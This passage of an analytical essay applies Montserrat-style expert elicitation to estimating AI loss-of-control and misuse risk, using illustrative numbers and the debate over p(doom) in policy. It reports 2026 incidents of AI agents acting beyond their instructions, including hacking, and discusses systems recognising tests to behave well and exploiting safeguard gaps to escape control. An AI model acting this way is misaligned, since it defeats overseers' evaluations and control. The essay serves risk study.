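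The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for a related pattern in its 2022 tournament, in which 169 participants forecast both near-term events and risks over the century. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, its account of the first results, 38 of the 172 questions have resolved, and accuracy on them was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk.

This suggests that weighting these people by their short-term accuracy would have changed the pooled estimate very little. It does not show that skill fails to carry over, since nobody knows the right answers to the long-term questions. The result is also limited because some of the questions were about hydrogen prices and carbon capture, and because the groups differed little in accuracy.

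Two simple rules, that nothing would change and that the current trend would continue, were at least as accurate as the individual forecasters. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but no more accurate than the trend rule. A panel on AI could therefore include the trend rule as an extra expert on the seed questions. If the human experts could not beat it on questions about abilities, the analyst should use the trend for that step, following the Montserrat practice of preferring a model wherever a usable one exists.

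### Repeating the assessment

The Montserrat scientists learned from repetition because they could compare each round with what the volcano had done since the last. The same interval between rounds may be too long for AI, which gains new abilities every year, while the volcano only became more or less active. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under human direction, warns that annual assessments would be too slow if abilities advance quickly. It cites a finding that the length of task AI systems can complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months. At that pace, task length nearly triples between two six-monthly rounds and rises eightfold in a year.

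*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that workshop participants generally agreed that analysts should update their estimates when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. Such changes would be the release of a much more capable system, a new kind of attack, an important test result or the failure of an assumption. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers that are easier to check, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. The Montserrat committee treated its figures as expired after a significant event but never defined "significant event", so a panel would improve on its practice by naming triggers in advance.

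### Whether the incidents of 2026 count as precursors

On Montserrat, small flows and explosions were common, and the scientists used them to judge the larger ones. The nearest equivalents for AI are incidents in which agents acted beyond their instructions. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed such cases in July, including hacking by three Anthropic models.

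An analyst could count these incidents and multiply the count by the chance that one would have grown into a permanent loss of control. Suppose developers disclose four in a year, and experts put that chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The expected number of such losses per year is then between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 25. Four incidents are consistent with a true rate of about 1.4 to 9 a year, a factor of less than 7, while the experts' range spans a factor of 1,000. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore still comes from the judgment that the count was supposed to replace.

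The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) argues that the incidents mostly reflected flaws in oversight and engineering, which developers can fix with known security practices, rather than mysterious new abilities. An agent that gets out because somebody configured a test badly is good evidence that safeguards have gaps, but much weaker evidence about whether a system would keep resisting once people tried to stop it. The incidents are still precursors, but mainly of the second step in the chain.

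A useful count of incidents also needs a measure of how much agents are used. If incidents rise from 4 to 12 while the use of agents quadruples, the rate per use has fallen by a quarter. The count also depends on people reporting incidents. The observatory's instruments recorded the volcano's flows, whereas the public learns about most AI incidents when a developer discloses them. The workshop participants noted that near misses are poorly documented, and pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which a neutral body collects reports that companies hesitated to give directly to regulators.

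### Tests and experts that may mislead

Unlike a volcano, an AI system might behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and see no misbehaviour. If the system acts the same way in use, they can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 percent of cases. If it recognised 900 of the trials as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 are informative and the limit rises to about 3 percent. If it recognised all of them, the trials set no limit, and running more of them would not help.

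It is uncertain how far this affected earlier systems. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, which includes a system's knowledge of its own circumstances, "weakly implausible" on the evidence up to mid-2025. The rating fell to "highly implausible" under stricter scoring and could rise to "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring. An analyst should not apply that rating to systems more than a year newer. It is safer to treat the detection of tests as a separate branch with a wide range.

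The same difficulty affects language models that stand in for human experts, because they are the kind of system being assessed. The workshop participants warned that the models' answers could become biased as the models grow more capable. Many of the human experts who know the most work for the companies whose products they would judge. The Montserrat committee depended on the observatory for its data, but the observatory had no commercial interest in the volcano.

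An employee may understate a danger that threatens the company's plans, but other influences push estimates up. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that a safety researcher at Anthropic gave this estimate for the next ten years. People who worry about AI are more likely to take safety jobs, and people who believe in the technology's power are more likely to build it. As on Montserrat, the seed questions would not reveal either tendency in the answers that matter.

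Excluding everyone who works for a developer would deprive the panel of much of the knowledge it needs. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies hold the most informative data on how far AI is automating AI research. It seems better to include some employees, name their employers, and publish the pooled answer with and without them. If the two answers are close, the conflict of interest matters less. The panel's chair and analysts should come from outside the developers. The workshop participants add that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it.

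### Three steps with invented numbers

Suppose a panel gives these 90 percent ranges for the probabilities of the three steps over the next two years. The numbers are invented, and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | 90 percent range | High ÷ low | Variance of the logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system has the necessary abilities | 0.2 to 0.4 | 2 | 0.04 | 1% |
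| Its safeguards have a gap it could use | 0.05 to 0.2 | 4 | 0.18 | 4% |
| It uses the gap and people cannot regain control | 0.0001 to 0.1 | 1,000 | 4.41 | 95% |

The analyst treats each probability as lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a normal curve. This is convenient for ranges that cover several factors of ten. A 90 percent range spans 3.29 standard deviations of a normal curve, so for each step:

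variance of the logarithm = (ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29)²

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add. The total is 4.63, and the 90 percent range of the product spans a factor of:

e^(3.29 × √4.63) ≈ 1,200

The median is about 1 in 11,000, with a range from 1 in 390,000 to 1 in 320.

The third step accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the answer. If researchers measured the first step exactly, the answer's range would narrow only from a factor of about 1,200 to 1,150. If they instead narrowed the third step from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10, the range would fall to a factor of 16. The panel can therefore see that research on the third step would help most, although it is also the step that researchers can test least.

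The average is much higher than the median, at about 1 in 1,300 after the analyst cuts off the few draws in which the third probability exceeds 1, which a lognormal curve allows. Raising the top of the third range from 0.1 to 0.3 more than doubles the average, so one expert's opinion about the worst plausible case could matter more than everything the panel knows about the other two steps.

Bates met the same problem in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which put the best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent. He argues that averages are misleading when the steps are uncertain by several factors of ten, and that we more probably than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. That fairly describes where most of the probability lies. But an official who needs one figure for the chance of a disaster should still use the average, as with the experts' answers on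 Kolumbo, because the unlikely worlds where the risk is high matter most for the decision.

The calculation assumes that errors in the three ranges are unrelated. If the panel were too optimistic or too pessimistic about all three steps together, the combined range would run from 1 in a million to 1 in 125, a factor of 8,000. The errors may well be related, since a system that is better than expected at software is probably also better at finding gaps in safeguards. With three steps, an analyst has only three pairs to check for such connections, while the 23 inputs of the loss-of-control simulation described earlier have 253 pairs, far too many to ask experts about.

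The wording of the questions also matters. Experts might estimate the probability of each step given only the same starting event, rather than given all the earlier steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that multiplying these estimates would then be correct only if the steps were independent given that event and everyone had defined them in the same way.

### Why misuse is easier to estimate

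For misuse, more of the steps leave a record. Criminals had victims before AI existed, and companies and governments have counted some of the attacks. Insurers have a standard model for such losses, which *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies to AI risk. The total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N

Here N is the number of events and each Z is the size of one loss. The simplest version assumes that events arrive at random at a steady rate. For ransomware, an analyst can estimate N and the spread of Z from past cases, and ask experts how much AI will change them. For loss of control, there are no past cases from which to estimate either, and the first event might be so large that a second could not happen.

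Researchers can also run controlled experiments on misuse, in which they give one group of novices an AI system and another group only ordinary tools, then compare how far each gets with a difficult task. The workshop participants suggest comparing these results with a risk model's estimates before adding them to the model, which would check one branch at a time. In an experiment on loss of control, the intention comes from the AI system rather than a person, and the system may recognise that it is in an experiment.

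The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue also lets two teams of analysts break a cyber attack into the same steps and compare their answers. No such catalogue exists for loss of control, biological weapons or manipulation. The workshop participants also warn that as criminals adopt AI in ways that leave no trace, researchers will increasingly lose the record of what attacks look like without it.

These advantages are strongest for crimes that happen often. An AI-assisted biological attack is also a misuse risk, but it has few precedents, and its probability would depend on a branch about as uncertain as the third one in the example. The Montserrat method should therefore work best for frequent cyber crime, where the seed questions can be nearly the same as the target questions, and worst for permanent loss of control. A single number for "AI risk" would combine a partly measured quantity with one that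 is mostly judgment, and an official could not tell how much of it to trust.

### The case against using such figures in policy

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports rising public interest in "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on such estimates. They discuss extinction, which is narrower than loss of control, but most of their argument applies to both.

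In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways: from past cases, from a reliable theory, or from a record of good judgment. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can calculate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters have no comparable cases or theory for AI, so they have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

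They also argue that forecasters' track records can't show who is right, because exaggerating rare dangers barely affects a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster came out ahead.

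Those figures assume that the two people answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, as experts do in an elicitation, the effect of chance in the outcomes mostly cancels out, and the number of questions needed falls to about 100,000. Only about 1,000 of these would have a true probability below 1 percent, and only those would matter. The exaggeration is therefore detectable in principle, but the practical objection still holds, because no panel will answer a thousand relevant questions about rare AI events.

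They also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They add that numbers communicate poorly. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for example, gave her own figure as 15 percent and described herself as an optimist.

Their most important objection concerns legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and "an expert feels it is 10 percent" is not such a reason, especially when the burden falls more heavily on some groups than others. Multiplying a guess by a nearly infinite loss can also justify almost any policy. They don't object to forecasts of technical milestones, where a forecaster can build a track record, and they want governments to choose measures that would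 help even if the risk proved negligible.

### The case for using them

A government that refuses to use a probability still has to act as if the risk were high or low. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader of their essay replied that this is also a claim about the future, and that estimates too unreliable to support restrictions are also too unreliable to support confidence that restrictions would backfire. The reader added that policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible.

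The contrast with asteroids also leaves out intermediate cases such as Montserrat. A volcano is a purely physical system, yet the government kept people out of their homes while scientists gave it probabilities based partly on judgment. Few people now call that illegitimate. It helped that residents could see the volcano and that the most probable accidents were of a kind that had happened before. Supporters of AI estimates cannot yet point to a visible hazard or similar past accidents, so they have a heavier duty to show how they got each number.

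The figures are more useful for comparing measures than for announcing a total. In the invented example, suppose a government could either halve the chance of a gap in the safeguards or spend the same money on cutting the chance of the first step by a quarter. Better safeguards would remove half the risk and the other measure a quarter, whatever the third probability is, so the ranking holds across the whole 1,200-fold range. The workshop participants make a similar point about separate models, which may disagree about the total damage but agree on which measure does the most good.

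This only works if the measures act on the same chain. If people could also lose control gradually, by handing decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back, better safeguards against escape might do nothing to prevent that. The share of total risk they removed would then depend on how likely the gradual path was. Strict exclusion on Montserrat had the same weakness, since it worked well against dome collapses but much less well against surges.

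The total matters again when deciding whether a measure is worth its cost. Halving the risk in the example lowers it by 1 in 2,600 on average, but by only 1 in 770,000 at the bottom of the range and by 1 in 650 at the top. A doctoral researcher, in a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter, recommends first asking how high the risk would have to be before the government would pay for the measure, and only then whether the estimate is above or below that level. If a government would act at 1 in 100,000, the invented average of 1 in 1,300 is clearly high enough. If it would act only at 1 in 1,000, the estimate is not precise enough to decide, because a small change to the third range would move the average above that level.

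Sarma and colleagues add that a forecast on its own, such as a 20 percent chance of some event, gives an official little information about whether a given action would change that chance. This matters more for AI than it did on Montserrat, where no decision could make the volcano less dangerous. Developers and governments can change the hazard itself, so a probability of losing control is incomplete unless the panel also states what it assumes they will do. Experts could give separate estimates for conditions such as current safeguards, stronger monitoring and a delayed release.

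Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubts that this is possible, because companies already try to make their products controllable and there is no case without safety work to compare against. That objection is sound for a forecast of what would happen if nobody did anything, but a panel does not need that case. The Montserrat analysts compared four places where people might live, and an AI panel could likewise compare specific sets of safeguards, each described well enough for someone to check later whether the developer had put it in place.
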